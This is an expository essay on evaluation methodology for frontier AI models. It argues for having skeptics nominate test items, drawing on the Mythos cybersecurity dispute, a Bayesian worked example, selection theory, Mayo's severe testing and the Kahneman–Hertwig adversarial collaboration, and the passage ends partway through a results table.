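# Letting Skeptics Choose the Tests in AI Capability and Safety Evaluations

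## What it means to let skeptics choose the tests

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models make claims about what a model can do, such as repair faulty software on its own, and what it will refuse to do, such as help someone make a weapon. They usually support such a claim with an evaluation, a structured test of the model, and usually pick the test themselves. Who picks the test matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, because governments and customers use the results to decide what to allow and what to buy.

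An alternative is to let skeptics, the people who expect the claim to fail, choose the questions. A pass on their questions is harder to dismiss than a pass on the developer's own. But skeptics can pick unfair questions, and developers can prepare for the test or manipulate how it is run, so both sides need to be bound by rules. No standard set of such rules exists, although people in several fields have tried many parts of one.

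### The parts of an evaluation

In a 2025 call for research proposals, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy used "evaluation" to mean the whole process of measuring a model's performance, from setting the test conditions to reporting the results. Five parts of that process matter here: the claim, the items, the harness, the elicitation and the grading.

The claim is the statement under test. An item is one task, question or situation that the tester gives the model and scores. A benchmark is a ready-made set of items with a scoring rule. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to define what they are measuring before they run any tests, and to write down what the definition leaves out (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026).

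The harness is the software around a model that feeds it the task, keeps its memory and gives it tools such as a web browser. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares three harnesses on five models and argues that published scores mix what a model can do with what its harness lets it do. If a team runs its own model in a polished harness and a rival's model in a crude one, it has partly compared the harnesses.

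Elicitation is the effort a tester spends on prompts, tools and settings to bring out the best a model can do. The score will understate the model's ability if the tester does too little of this, and overstate it if the tester tunes the prompts on the items used for the final score. The International Network therefore suggests splitting the items, with two to five for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. The tester should not look at the final-score items until tuning is over.

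Grading turns the model's output into a score. A program can mark multiple-choice answers. For open-ended work, testers often use a second model as the judge and check a sample of its marks against human ones. The score also depends on how repeated tries are counted. A model that succeeds once in ten tries gets full marks if one success is enough, but only 10% if the grader averages the tries.

Whoever controls these parts has considerable control over the result, and for published results that is mostly the developer. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that eleven developers highlighted in their announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2 percent were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5 percent appeared in only one release. Outsiders write many of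 these tests, but 43.9 percent of the benchmark authors had industry affiliations, compared with 39.0 percent in academia.

Developers seem mostly honest about the scores they report. The research group Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with its own runs of models from 2023 to 2025, and most agreed closely. This is only one benchmark, but it suggests that skeptics have more reason to worry about which tests developers choose to report than about false scores.

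Sometimes a third party holds the test items, rather than the developer or the people who expect a failure. For example, the US standards agency NIST launched a program in 2026 that runs models on test data they have not seen, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### A dispute that neither side's test could settle

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) believed the model's skills in finding and exploiting software flaws "could reshape cybersecurity". The company restricted access and showcased some of the flaws the model had found, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Anthropic had picked the examples, the harness and the settings, and most outsiders could not run the model. Many doubters were unconvinced. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program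 curl, called the affair "an amazingly successful marketing stunt", according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

The best-known counter-test came within days, from a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort took flaws from Anthropic's showcase, extracted the relevant code and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight spotted a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, and one fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw. Anthropic's critics widely cited this as proof that Mythos was nothing special.

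Anthropic's supporters had their own reasons to dismiss Fort's results. The LessWrong essay points out that Fort's models received the right code along with hints about what to look for, whereas Anthropic had essentially told Mythos to find a vulnerability in a whole program. It also notes the company's commercial interest. Fort had plainly stated the main limit, which was that the experiments did not show that the small models could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish. Many people who cited the results left this out.

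A third company, Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, then set the test differently. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it gave five models the entire file containing each flaw, without the strong hints, and ran each model eight times. By Semgrep's scoring, no model fully identified either flaw. DeepSeek R1, which had caught the FreeBSD flaw in Fort's test, missed it in five of Semgrep's eight whole-file runs and returned nothing in the other three. The models did better when Semgrep showed them only the faulty function, so the result depended largely on how much code the tester had already ruled out.

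The results also depended on which program was tested. Skeptics often cited curl, where Mythos found just one low-severity vulnerability, but curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world. Supporters pointed to the Firefox browser, whose developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 and credited Mythos with 271 of them.

Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), split the claim in two. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in exploiting known flaws, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It could not tell how much of the jump in finding new flaws came from the model and how much from a surge in spending on the search. Epoch also found that some people had compared an early version of Mythos with rival models, while others had compared the stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners.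 The two sides could have settled much of this before anyone ran a model by agreeing on which skill they meant, which version to test, and how much code to show it.

### Three kinds of claim

A skeptic doubts a particular claim. Someone who thinks a model's hacking skills are exaggerated, for example, will readily believe a developer who says the model cannot break into a bank. Three kinds of claim come up in evaluations of frontier models, and each has different doubters.

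| Claim | What the skeptic expects | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| "The model can do X" | Inability | A task the model does not solve |
| "The model cannot do dangerous X" | Ability | A dangerous task the model does solve |
| "The safeguards hold" | A breach | A harmful or forbidden act that gets past the safeguards |

"Failure" always means that the claim was false on a test item. If the claim is that a model cannot do something dangerous, a failure is an item on which the model succeeds.

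A developer's incentives also depend on what it wants to show. It has strong reason to spend heavily on elicitation when it wants to show off an ability, but weak elicitation helps its case when it wants to show that a dangerous ability is missing. In that situation, the skeptic wants the best prompts and tools. Open Philanthropy asked for tests that can "rule in" serious risks, meaning that a strong result would be compelling evidence of dangerous ability. A low score after weak elicitation cannot rule the risk out.

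Safeguards are the technical measures developers add to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. A model may be able to do something and still refuse, so a skeptic of the safeguards tries to get past the refusal. This is a different test from measuring what the model can do, and the International Network leaves it out of its guidance on automated evaluations. The network does ask testers to record whether safeguards were on. That record matters when someone claims a model can't do a task, because a refusal caused by safeguards can look just like a lack of skill.

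### How each side can tilt a test

Cherry-picking means choosing items or results because they favor one side, then presenting them as typical. Developers have many opportunities to do this. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, published in Asterisk, describes the easiest method, which is to report only the benchmarks on which a model beats its competitors.

Critics can mislead readers with a single embarrassing answer. Stanford HAI, in *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), notes that a model may solve a complex differential equation and then insist that 2.11 is greater than 2.9. A developer could report only the equation, and a critic only the decimals. Both examples would be real, but readers still wouldn't know how often the model gets things wrong.

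Gaming means raising a score without making the claim truer, for instance by training on the test. Suspicion of gaming can lead people to distrust a result even when nobody has shown any wrongdoing. OpenAI's model o3 scored 25 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems on which earlier models had scored under 2 percent. Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI had run the test itself, had used far more computing power and had access to the benchmark. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, but it gives skeptics a reason to doubt the score.

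Skeptics can game a test as well. A critic who wants to prove a model is dangerous can include part of the answer in the prompt. One who wants to prove a model is useless can lower its score by testing an old version or switching off its ability to reason at length before answering.

Something like the second problem is common in academic research, though not necessarily on purpose. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among those it could rank, the median paper's models trailed the best one publicly available at the time of testing by 10.45 points on an index of capability, roughly a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. *Frontier Lag* estimates that 52.5 percent of the abstracts nevertheless draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Only 21.2 percent of the full-text articles on reasoning models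 disclosed whether the reasoning was on or off. *Frontier Lag* does not allege bad faith, and many of these researchers are surely not skeptics, but a reader who takes such a paper as evidence of what AI cannot do will still be misled.

### The protocol, step by step

A protocol for skeptic-chosen tests has to close off these routes for both sides. In outline it has eight steps.

1. State the claim. The developer and the skeptics agree on a sentence that a result could contradict, on the exact version of the model, and on the score that counts as a pass. "The model can reason" will not do. At the workshop that Stanford HAI describes, researchers showed their views by walking to different parts of the room, and they had almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for an AI system.
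2. Nominate. Skeptics propose items on which they expect a failure. These are the nominated items. A skeptic of Mythos might have nominated curl.
3. Check. Reviewers carry out a fairness check, removing items that are ill-posed, wrongly keyed, unsolvable or outside the claim. The surviving items form the pool.
4. Draw. Someone whom neither side controls draws the final test from the pool at random. Each side may first get some strikes, which are rights to remove a fixed number of items.
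5. Run. A tester puts the items to the model, with a harness and a level of elicitation that both sides accepted beforehand. The developer does not see the items until then.
6. Grade. Graders apply rules that the two sides fixed in advance, preferably without knowing who nominated which item.
7. Pay. Skeptics receive money for the failures they find, much as in a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for each qualifying flaw.
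8. Interpret. Readers adjust for the fact that opponents chose the items, which is why a pass tells them more than a failure.

The targeting factor is the odds of failure on a skeptic's tasks divided by the odds of failure on randomly drawn tasks. Suppose a model fails 10 percent of random tasks (odds of 1 to 9) and 50 percent of the skeptic's tasks (odds of 1 to 1). The targeting factor is then 9, and taking 50 percent as the model's everyday failure rate would give a figure five times too high.

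### Where the pieces come from

An early statement of the idea for language models is Smith (2012), in *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language*. Noah Smith, then at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a game with three roles, which people or programs could play. "John" selects real pieces of text. "Zellig" takes each one and makes a corrupted copy. "Claude" sees the real text and the corrupted one in random order and has to pick the fake. (Smith named this role after the mathematician Claude Shannon, and it has no connection with Anthropic's models.) Over N pairs the score is

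S = (number of pairs in which Claude picks the fake) / N

Claude wants a high S and Zellig wants a low one. Pure guessing gives 0.5. Smith recognized the problem of unfair items. If Zellig just copies the real text, every Claude will score about 0.5 and the results will be uninformative. A good Zellig is hard for the models of its time, but harder for some than for others. Smith has John, who succeeds when S is high, select the raw material, so the adversary does not control everything. Smith leaves open whether the players could cheat or collude, and reports a colleague's worry that researchers might focus on S and forget about language. However, the game compares systems with one another, and it involves no payment and no public claim for people to disagree about.

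Other parts of the approach come from other fields. Psychologists developed adversarial collaboration, in which investigators with clashing theoretical models design studies together to test their competing predictions (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*). Bug bounties come from computer security. Dataset researchers have long collected questions that models get wrong, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives two examples. In adversarial filtering, researchers replace wrong answer options that a model can easily spot until the questions become hard. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, includes only questions that leading models failed. Both methods select items based on a model's actual failure, whereas a skeptic nominates an item because they expect a model to fail it.

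The procedure in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), in which models both set and take the tests, may be the closest recent parallel. One model writes a question and its own answer. The question counts only if no objection to its wording succeeds and the answer survives criticism from every other model in the group. A second model then tries to answer, and the first either accepts the attempt or challenges it before an adjudicator. The procedure covers nominating, checking, running and grading tests, but it leaves out the human skeptics such tests are supposed to convince.

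No company, government institute or standards body is publicly known to have adopted the whole sequence. NIST's January 2026 draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers the process from setting objectives and selecting benchmarks to reporting results. The International Network's guidance builds on that draft and recommends preregistration, in which testers settle their methods before collecting data. It is written for testers who use existing evaluations and does not cover how to build new ones.

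## What a pass or a failure proves when an opponent chose the items

Readers usually learn more from a pass on a skeptic's items than from a failure. How far this holds depends on the kind of claim, how good the skeptic is at finding failures, and whether readers take that skill into account.

### Averages, universal claims and single cases

"The model completes 98 percent of routine bug fixes" is a claim about an average. A skeptic's items cannot test it directly, because the skeptic is looking for the 2 percent that the model fails and will probably find some of them.

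"The model will never help anyone make a nerve agent" is a claim about every case, so one valid failure refutes it, no matter who found it or how long they searched. Safety claims often take this form, and skeptics' items are a good way to test them. But no number of passes can prove such a claim. A model that fails one time in a thousand will usually pass twenty items, even if a skeptic picked them.

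One real success is enough to prove the claim that the model can find a serious flaw in a well-audited operating system, so the developer may pick the example, as Anthropic did with the OpenBSD flaw. Part of the argument over Mythos confused whether the model could find such a flaw, which the OpenBSD case showed, with how often it would, which the meager result on curl was evidence about.

People often make claims that sound universal when they mean something weaker. A developer who says "the safeguards hold" may only mean that breaches are rare. A single breach would refute the literal claim but would be little evidence against what the developer meant.

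### A worked example

Suppose a tester has a model that is either good, failing 2 percent of the tasks in scope, or poor, failing 20 percent, and cannot tell which from the outside. The tester runs it on twenty tasks drawn at random, and it passes them all. A good model would do this with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, and a poor one with probability 0.80²⁰, or about 0.012. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 58, so the tester should multiply their prior odds that the model is good by 58.

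If a skeptic with a targeting factor of 4 chooses the twenty tasks, each model's odds of failing a task are multiplied by 4. The good model's odds rise from 1:49 to 4:49, a failure rate of 7.5 percent. The poor model's rise from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50 percent. The good model still gets a clean pass about 21 percent of the time, but the poor one gets one only about once in a million tries. A clean pass therefore favors "good" by about 218,000 to 1.

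A failure, by contrast, is weaker evidence when the skeptic chose the tasks. If a reader knows only that the model failed at least one of the twenty, that favors "poor" by about 3 to 1 with random tasks but by only 1.26 to 1 with the skeptic's. The good model would also fail at least one of the skeptic's tasks 79 percent of the time.

| Who chose the twenty tasks | Good model fails | Poor model fails | A clean pass favors "good" by | At least one failure favors "poor" by |
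|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic, factor 4 | 7.5% | 50% | 218,000 to 1 | 1.26 to 1 |
| Random draw, factor 1 | 2% | 20% | 58 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Secret friend of the developer, factor ¼ | 0.5% | 5.9% | 3 to 1 | 7.3 to 1 |

The exact number of failures is much more informative than the fact that a model failed at least once. Each failure in place of a pass divides the odds that the model is the good one by 12.25. This holds for both random tasks and the skeptic's, because targeting multiplies both models' odds of failure by the same number. A model that fails exactly one of the skeptic's twenty tasks is still favored to be the good one by about 18,000 to 1. With four failures the odds are about 10 to 1, and with five they favor the poor model.

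This means that if the two sides require a perfect score on the skeptic's tasks, the good model will usually fail. If they allow four failures, the good model passes 98.5 percent of the time and the poor one 0.6 percent. With twenty random tasks, the most balanced rule allows one failure, and the good model passes 94 percent of the time and the poor one 7 percent. The skeptic's tasks therefore produce fewer mistakes in both directions, provided everyone knows the targeting factor.

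### How the result collapses

The figure of 218,000 holds only if the items are independent, meaning that once you know which model you have, its result on one item doesn't help you predict its result on the next. Skeptics' items can easily break this assumption, since a skeptic who finds one good trick may submit twenty versions of it. If the twenty items test only five distinct weaknesses, and the model passes or fails all versions of a weakness together, a clean pass favors "good" by only 22 to 1. If they all test a single weakness, the ratio is 1.8 to 1.

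It also assumes that the skeptic is good at choosing items the model will fail. If the skeptic does no better than a random draw, the ratio falls back to 58. The pass mark may also be too lenient. If the two sides allow four failures because they expect a factor of 4, but the skeptic chooses no better than at random, the poor model passes 63 percent of the time.

A skeptic who secretly wants the model to pass does even more damage. With a factor of ¼, a clean pass is worth 3 to 1. Even a small suspicion of this weakens the result. If readers think there is a 1 percent chance that the skeptic is rigging the test with that factor, and otherwise trust the factor of 4, the 218,000 drops to about 72. At a 10 percent chance, it drops to about 9. The poor model would pass an honest skeptic's test about once in a million tries but a rigged test about 30 percent of the time, so rigging quickly becomes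 the best explanation for a poor model's clean pass. A skeptic's track record is therefore worth more than another twenty items. An unclaimed reward for finding failures has the same weakness, since it is evidence only if able people tried to claim it.

Finally, the example assumes that the skeptic's targeting raises both models' odds of failure equally. Unsolvable items violate this assumption because both models always fail them, which adds failures without helping to tell the models apart.

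### Why a skeptic's failure rate is not a general one

Say a model fails 6 of a skeptic's 20 items. To get from there to its failure rate on ordinary tasks, divide the odds of failure by the targeting factor:

general odds = (6 / 14) / targeting factor

With a factor of 1, the general failure rate is 30 percent. With a factor of 4 it is about 10 percent, and with a factor of 9, as in the example that introduced the term, it is under 5 percent. Chance widens the range further, because six failures in twenty are consistent with failure rates on the skeptic's items from about 12 to 54 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). With a factor of 4, that means general rates from about 3 to 23 percent.

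We can't tell from the twenty results which factor is right, because a mediocre model facing a skeptic who picks items aimlessly would get the same score as a fairly good model facing one who is skilled at finding its weaknesses. Telling these cases apart requires running randomly drawn items as well, and a test can combine the results from both kinds of items in one estimate.

### When selected evidence beats random evidence

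The worked example suggests that evidence from a partisan can be better than a random sample. Economists have studied how general this is. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compare two ways of informing an evaluator who must act on an unknown quantity θ, such as a student's ability or a drug's effect. Each observation is θ plus noise:

X = θ + ε

In the random experiment, the evaluator sees n independent draws. In the selected experiment, someone with an interest in the outcome looks at a larger number of draws, k, and shows the evaluator the n highest. The evaluator knows k and allows for it. One example is the French *agrégation*, a competitive examination for teachers, in which candidates draw two subjects at random and speak on the one they prefer.

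If selection only shifts the observations upward, the evaluator can easily correct for it by subtracting the shift. The important question is whether the selected observations also cluster more tightly around their new center. The main theorems make this precise. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the noise, which gives the probability that the noise falls below a given value, and let f be the density of the noise.

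- With one observation (n = 1), a larger k helps the evaluator if −log F is logconcave, which means that its own logarithm curves downward. A larger k hurts if −log F is logconvex, so that the logarithm curves upward.
- With any number of observations, a larger k helps if f/F is logconcave. It hurts if f/F is logconvex and the noise has no upper limit.

(The second theorem also covers noise that does not simply add to θ. The condition there is that the ratio of f/F at a higher θ to f/F at a lower θ rises with the observation.)

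Normal noise meets the favorable condition. Its upper tail is thin, so the best of many draws tends to land in a narrow band. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten draws has a standard deviation of only 0.59. In the limit as k grows, the evaluator can learn θ exactly. Exponential noise, which has a long upper tail, is an unfavorable case. With the same standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten draws has a standard deviation of 1.24. The Gumbel distribution falls between the two, and under it selection only shifts the observations by a fixed amount.

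A skeptic shows the lowest draws rather than the highest. Di Tillio and colleagues extend the result to this case by reversing the distribution. For a single observation, showing the lowest draw helps the evaluator if −log(1 − F) is logconcave and hurts if it is logconvex. When the noise is symmetric, these conditions match the ones for showing the highest draw, so with normal noise a skeptic's selection informs the evaluator just as well as a supporter's. They also show that selection from the top and selection from the bottom cannot both hurt. A random draw is equivalent to taking two draws and flipping a coin to decide whether to show the higher or the lower, without saying which. Telling the evaluator which one it is can only add information, so at least one of the two selections must be as informative as a random draw or more so.

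How well this fits AI models depends on how their failures are distributed. You can learn a lot about a model's general ability from the skeptic's picks if its worst results are roughly what you would expect from that ability. You learn much less if the lower tail is long because the worst results are freak errors, like the mix-up over 2.11 and 2.9.

In the basic version of the model, the chooser sees the results before choosing, whereas a skeptic who nominates a test item has to guess the result. *Strategic Sample Selection* also covers a chooser who sees only a signal related to the results. The same condition, applied to the noise in that signal, still determines whether selection helps, provided the evaluator sees one observation and the remaining noise is well behaved.

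The other, more serious feature is that these theorems are about continuous scores, whereas most test items end in a pass or a fail. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) proves that when observations can take only a few values, and each value is possible whatever the truth, the information in a fixed number of selected observations falls to zero as the pool behind them grows. The worked example's good model would fail at least one of a hundred tasks 87 percent of the time, and the poor one almost always, so a skeptic who privately ran a hundred tasks and published one failure would reveal little about which model they had tested. The skeptic in the worked example provided more information because they had to commit to twenty items before seeing any results, and everyone then saw all twenty results.

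### Readers who do not allow for selection

An evaluator who doesn't know the data were selected always does worse than one who knows, but not always worse than with random data. Di Tillio and colleagues consider an evaluator who is equally inclined to accept or reject, with symmetric noise. A supporter shows the better of two draws, and the evaluator believes it is a single random draw. The evaluator wrongly accepts more often and wrongly rejects less often, and these effects cancel exactly, so the evaluator does as well as with random data. An evaluator who leaned slightly toward rejection would do better than with random data, because the supporter's bias offsets some of that caution. But as the supporter picks from more draws, the unsuspecting evaluator ends up accepting everything and learns nothing from the data.

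The effects reverse when skeptics choose the items. A reader who leans slightly toward believing the developer may gain from an undisclosed skeptic's pick, but one who sees only the worst result from a very large pool will reject every model. Uncertainty about the pool's size, k, also tends to hurt the evaluator. With Gumbel noise, selection is harmless when k is known, but any uncertainty about k makes the evaluator strictly worse off.

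The same paper covers the case in which both sides choose. In many common-law trials, each attorney may strike some jurors without giving a reason. Suppose a judge will set the sentence by one juror's opinion of the defendant's guilt, there are k jurors (an odd number), and each attorney may strike (k − 1)/2 of them. If the attorneys can foresee the opinions, the prosecution strikes the most lenient jurors and the defense strikes the harshest, which leaves the median juror. With normal noise, the median juror is a better guide than a random one. The same is true whenever the stronger condition, on f/F, and its mirror image both hold, so that selection from the top and selection from the bottom are both covered. Even without these conditions, the median juror does at least as well as a random one in at least one simple accept-or-reject problem.

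This is a reason to let both sides strike items, since the developer can remove the skeptic's most extreme items and the skeptic can remove the developer's showpieces. It assumes that both sides predict the results about equally well. If the whole pool comes from skeptics, every strike the developer uses well lowers the targeting factor, so a later pass is weaker evidence than the skeptics' reputation suggests.

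### What people did in the laboratory

The theory assumes that evaluators reason correctly about selection. Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, tested this assumption with an earlier, simpler model by the same three economists. Each of two bins held fifty balls, which were either all red or all blue with equal chances. A project was worth one point per red ball. A "researcher", who earned money only if the project went ahead, chose one bin to open. An "evaluator" saw the color and decided whether to give up 10, 40 or 70 points to implement the project. In half of the rounds, the researcher had secretly seen inside one bin before choosing.

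A researcher who peeks at one bin should open it if it is red and open the other if it is blue. Researchers did this 84 percent of the time. An evaluator who expects this should lower their estimate of the project's value after either color. Without peeking, the average value is 75 points after a red bin and 25 after a blue one. If the researcher peeks and always plays this way, the averages fall to 67 and 0, because the evaluator sees blue only when both bins are blue. So when the researcher peeks, evaluators should no longer implement the project after red at a cost of 70 or after blue at a cost of 10.

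The evaluators adjusted in the right direction, but not nearly enough. After red at a cost of 70, the rate of implementation should have gone from 100 percent to zero, but it went from 51 to 46. After blue at a cost of 10, it went from 60 to 43. Some of this second shortfall was reasonable, because the human researchers did not always play the best strategy, which made a project with a blue bin worth about 12 points on average, slightly more than it cost. Degan and colleagues also ran a session in which robots always played the best strategy, so this justification did not apply. Implementation fell from 88 to 37 percent after blue, and from 65 to 46 percent after red at a cost of 70. The study had only 36 evaluators, and they hesitated even in rounds without peeking, so not every error came from misreading the selection. Still, they earned more on average with peeking when the cost was 10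 or 40, and less when it was 70, much as the theory predicts.

Farina and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 414 students and reached a similar conclusion. A sender drew lettered balls from an urn that was either red or yellow and showed some of them to a receiver, who guessed the probability that the urn was red. An "A" was the strongest evidence for red, since it appeared on 45 percent of the balls in the red urn and 10 percent in the yellow one. When the sender had only one ball, an A, receivers guessed 0.82 on average, almost exactly the right answer. When the sender had picked the A from fifty balls, receivers guessed 0.64. If every sender had shown their best ball, the right answer would have been close to 0.50, because nearly every sender with fifty balls has an A from either urn.

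Some senders avoided showing good balls from a bad urn, so an A still carried some information. But receivers were too optimistic, by about 10 points out of 100 when the sender showed one ball out of fifty. With ten balls available, letting senders show three balls instead of one raised the correlation between the receivers' guesses and the truth from 0.26 to 0.62. With fifty available, it made no significant difference.

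In both experiments, the chooser wanted a favorable verdict. If people discount a skeptic's evidence as little as they discounted a supporter's, they will read too much into a list of embarrassing failures and may give too little credit for a pass on the skeptic's items. Neither experiment tested this, but the possibility is a good reason to publish the targeting factor, or at least a score on random items, next to any result on nominated items.

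### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo explains differently why surviving an opponent counts. In her account, data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning that the data agree with the claim and the test would very likely have given a worse result if the claim were false (Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*). She adds that the test must actually be capable of finding flaws, so a skeptic who tries sincerely but clumsily to find them does not make a test severe.

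In the worked example, suppose the claim is that a model fails fewer than 5 percent of tasks, and it passes all twenty it is given. If its true failure rate were exactly 5 percent, twenty random tasks would have had a 64 percent chance of exposing at least one failure, and twenty tasks from a skeptic with a factor of 4 would have had a 98 percent chance. The clean score is therefore strong support for the claim if the skeptic chose the tasks, but mediocre support if they were random.

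Mayo also warns against comparing a claim with only one rival. A single white swan counts infinitely in favor of "90 percent of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it hardly tests the first statement, since the true figure could be 30 percent. The 218,000 to 1 ratio has the same defect because it compares a failure rate of 2 percent only with one of 20 percent. If the rival model instead fails 5 percent of ordinary tasks, the same clean pass favors the good model by less than 10 to 1.

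Many Bayesians reject severity altogether. In a 2023 article, Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers point out that on this view the evidence depends only on how probable the actual data are under each hypothesis, not on what would have happened in a different outcome. Suppose a skeptic runs twenty items and the last one is a failure. The likelihood ratio is the same whether the skeptic had planned on twenty items or meant to keep going until one failed. Mayo thinks the plan matters a great deal, because a search that continues until it finds a failure will find one in any imperfect model. In *Severe Testing*, her answer to the 2023 article, she argues that a measure of evidence that ignores such plans can strongly support claims nobody has really probed, and that this is much of what went wrong in the fields whose results failed to replicate.

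Mayo and the Bayesians disagree less about skeptic-chosen tests than they seem to. How the skeptic chose the items changes the probability of failure on each one, so a Bayesian must account for it too, and the targeting factor does this. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the rule for ending the tests affects what the results show. Fixing the number of items in advance meets Mayo's requirement, and a Bayesian has no reason to object to it.

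### A pass is relative to whoever set the test

Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) argue in *Pseudointelligence* that a claim of intelligence means little until you say who is judging, so they make the opponent's ability part of the claim. They borrow this idea from the theory of pseudorandomness, in which a sequence counts as random only relative to an observer. A coin toss is random enough for someone watching with the naked eye, but not for someone with sensors on the coin and a computer fast enough to work out how it will land.

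In their setup, a capability is a source of acceptable answers to questions. An evaluator questions something it cannot look inside, choosing each question in light of the earlier answers, and then accepts it as the real capability or rejects it. The evaluator's power to tell a model from the real thing is

distinction = | P(evaluator accepts the model) − P(evaluator accepts the real capability) |

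The model and the evaluator learn from separate samples of the capability. A training method is pseudointelligent, relative to a given kind of evaluator, if for every capability in an agreed class the distinction is at most a small number ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

A developer who spends more on a model should expect skeptics to need more examples, computing power and rounds of questioning to test it. An evaluator made directly from a model cannot be used to validate that model, because the two do not learn independently. A report that a model passed is incomplete unless it describes the skeptics, including how many there were, how long they had and what tools they used. Twenty volunteers with an afternoon each might miss weak spots that a paid team could find with a month and a second model to help it search.

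Murty and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not establish whether a model behaves ethically. They also leave to later work a proof of how many examples an evaluator needs compared with the model it is judging. Until that proof exists, developers and skeptics have to estimate how strong a group of skeptics is by comparing how often models have failed its items with how often they have failed random ones.

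## How opponents agree on a test before the results are in

A tough test settles little if the losing side can say afterwards that it measured the wrong thing. To prevent this, psychologists use adversarial collaboration, in which both sides commit to a joint design before they see any data. The best-known rules come from Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* They presented the method as new, but acknowledged a few months later in an *Erratum* (2001) that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already done something similar.

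### The 2001 rules

Under the rules, a researcher who is tempted to write a critique of someone else's paper proposes a joint study instead. If the two sides hold very different theories or run their experiments very differently, they ask a colleague whom both trust to act as arbiter. The arbiter coordinates the work, settles disagreements and collects the data.

The two sides then agree on the details of a first study. Each tries to identify results that would change its mind at least a little, and explains in advance how it would interpret results that go against its theory. The arbiter writes all this down to prevent later arguments about who predicted what. If the sides disagree about unpublished data, the first study includes a replication that both accept.

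Both sides also accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more experiment after seeing the results, because people who dislike a result often come up with a good explanation that deserves a test. In a later lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman called this the key statement in the protocol. The limit of one experiment each is important too, because a side that could keep asking for more would eventually get a result it liked.

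The arbiter controls the data. Everyone signs a single article unless one side stops cooperating, in which case the arbiter may publish with the other side alone and the article must explain what happened. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the conclusions that both sides accept, and each side adds its own discussion, at a length fixed beforehand. Everyone works to agreed deadlines because, as Mellers and colleagues put it, "delay is likely to breed discord."

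### The dispute over Linda

The rules grew out of a dispute about a puzzle. The puzzle describes Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who as a student was deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that most people think Linda is more likely to be both a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They called the error a conjunction effect, and argued that people make it because Linda resembles their idea of a feminist bank teller more than their idea of a bank teller.

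Other psychologists found that the error often disappears when people estimate counts instead of probabilities, for example how many of 200 women like Linda are bank tellers. Kahneman and Tversky replied that it comes back when one group estimates the number of bank tellers and another the number of feminist bank tellers, so that nobody sees both questions.

Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist in the opposing camp, attributed the effect to the word "and". If you invite "friends and colleagues" to a party, you invite everyone who is either. Some people might likewise have read "bank tellers and active feminists" as including feminists who were not bank tellers. To test this, Hertwig asked people in Munich to estimate how many of 1,000 imaginary women like Linda fit each description. On average, they estimated that 132 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". The effect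 disappeared with the clearer wording "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", for which the average estimate was 125.

Kahneman objected that "who are" gives people a strong hint. Hertwig then suggested a third wording, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Kahneman accepted it as a fair test but predicted that the effect would remain, while Hertwig predicted that it would disappear. Barbara Mellers became the arbiter.

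In each experiment, different groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. In the first experiment, each student also estimated the number of high school teachers, a filler question that did not interest the researchers. The average estimates were as follows:

| Description | Experiment 1: one filler | Experiment 2: no fillers | Experiment 3: five fillers |
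|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not asked |

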